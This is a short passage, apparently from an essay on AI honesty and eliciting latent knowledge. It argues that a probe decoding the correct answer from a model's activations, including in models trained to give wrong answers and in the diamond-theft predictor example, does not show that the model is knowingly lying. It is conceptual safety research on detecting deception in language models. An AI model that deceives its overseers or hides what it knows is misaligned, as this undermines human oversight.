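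The believer is still not a liar, because they would sincerely answer that water contains demons if asked whether it contains hydrogen. Demski's level 1 reflects his view that deception requires knowing that one could have told the truth, and a successful probe does not establish that knowledge. When a probe finds the correct answer in one of the models trained to err for Bob, it shows that a decoder can get the answer from the activations, but not that the model represents its own output as false. A predictor might likewise track everything that matters about a theft in its own terms, without connecting any of it to the human question about the diamond. People with a good decoder could still stop the thief, but they would be wrong to conclude that the predictor had been lying.
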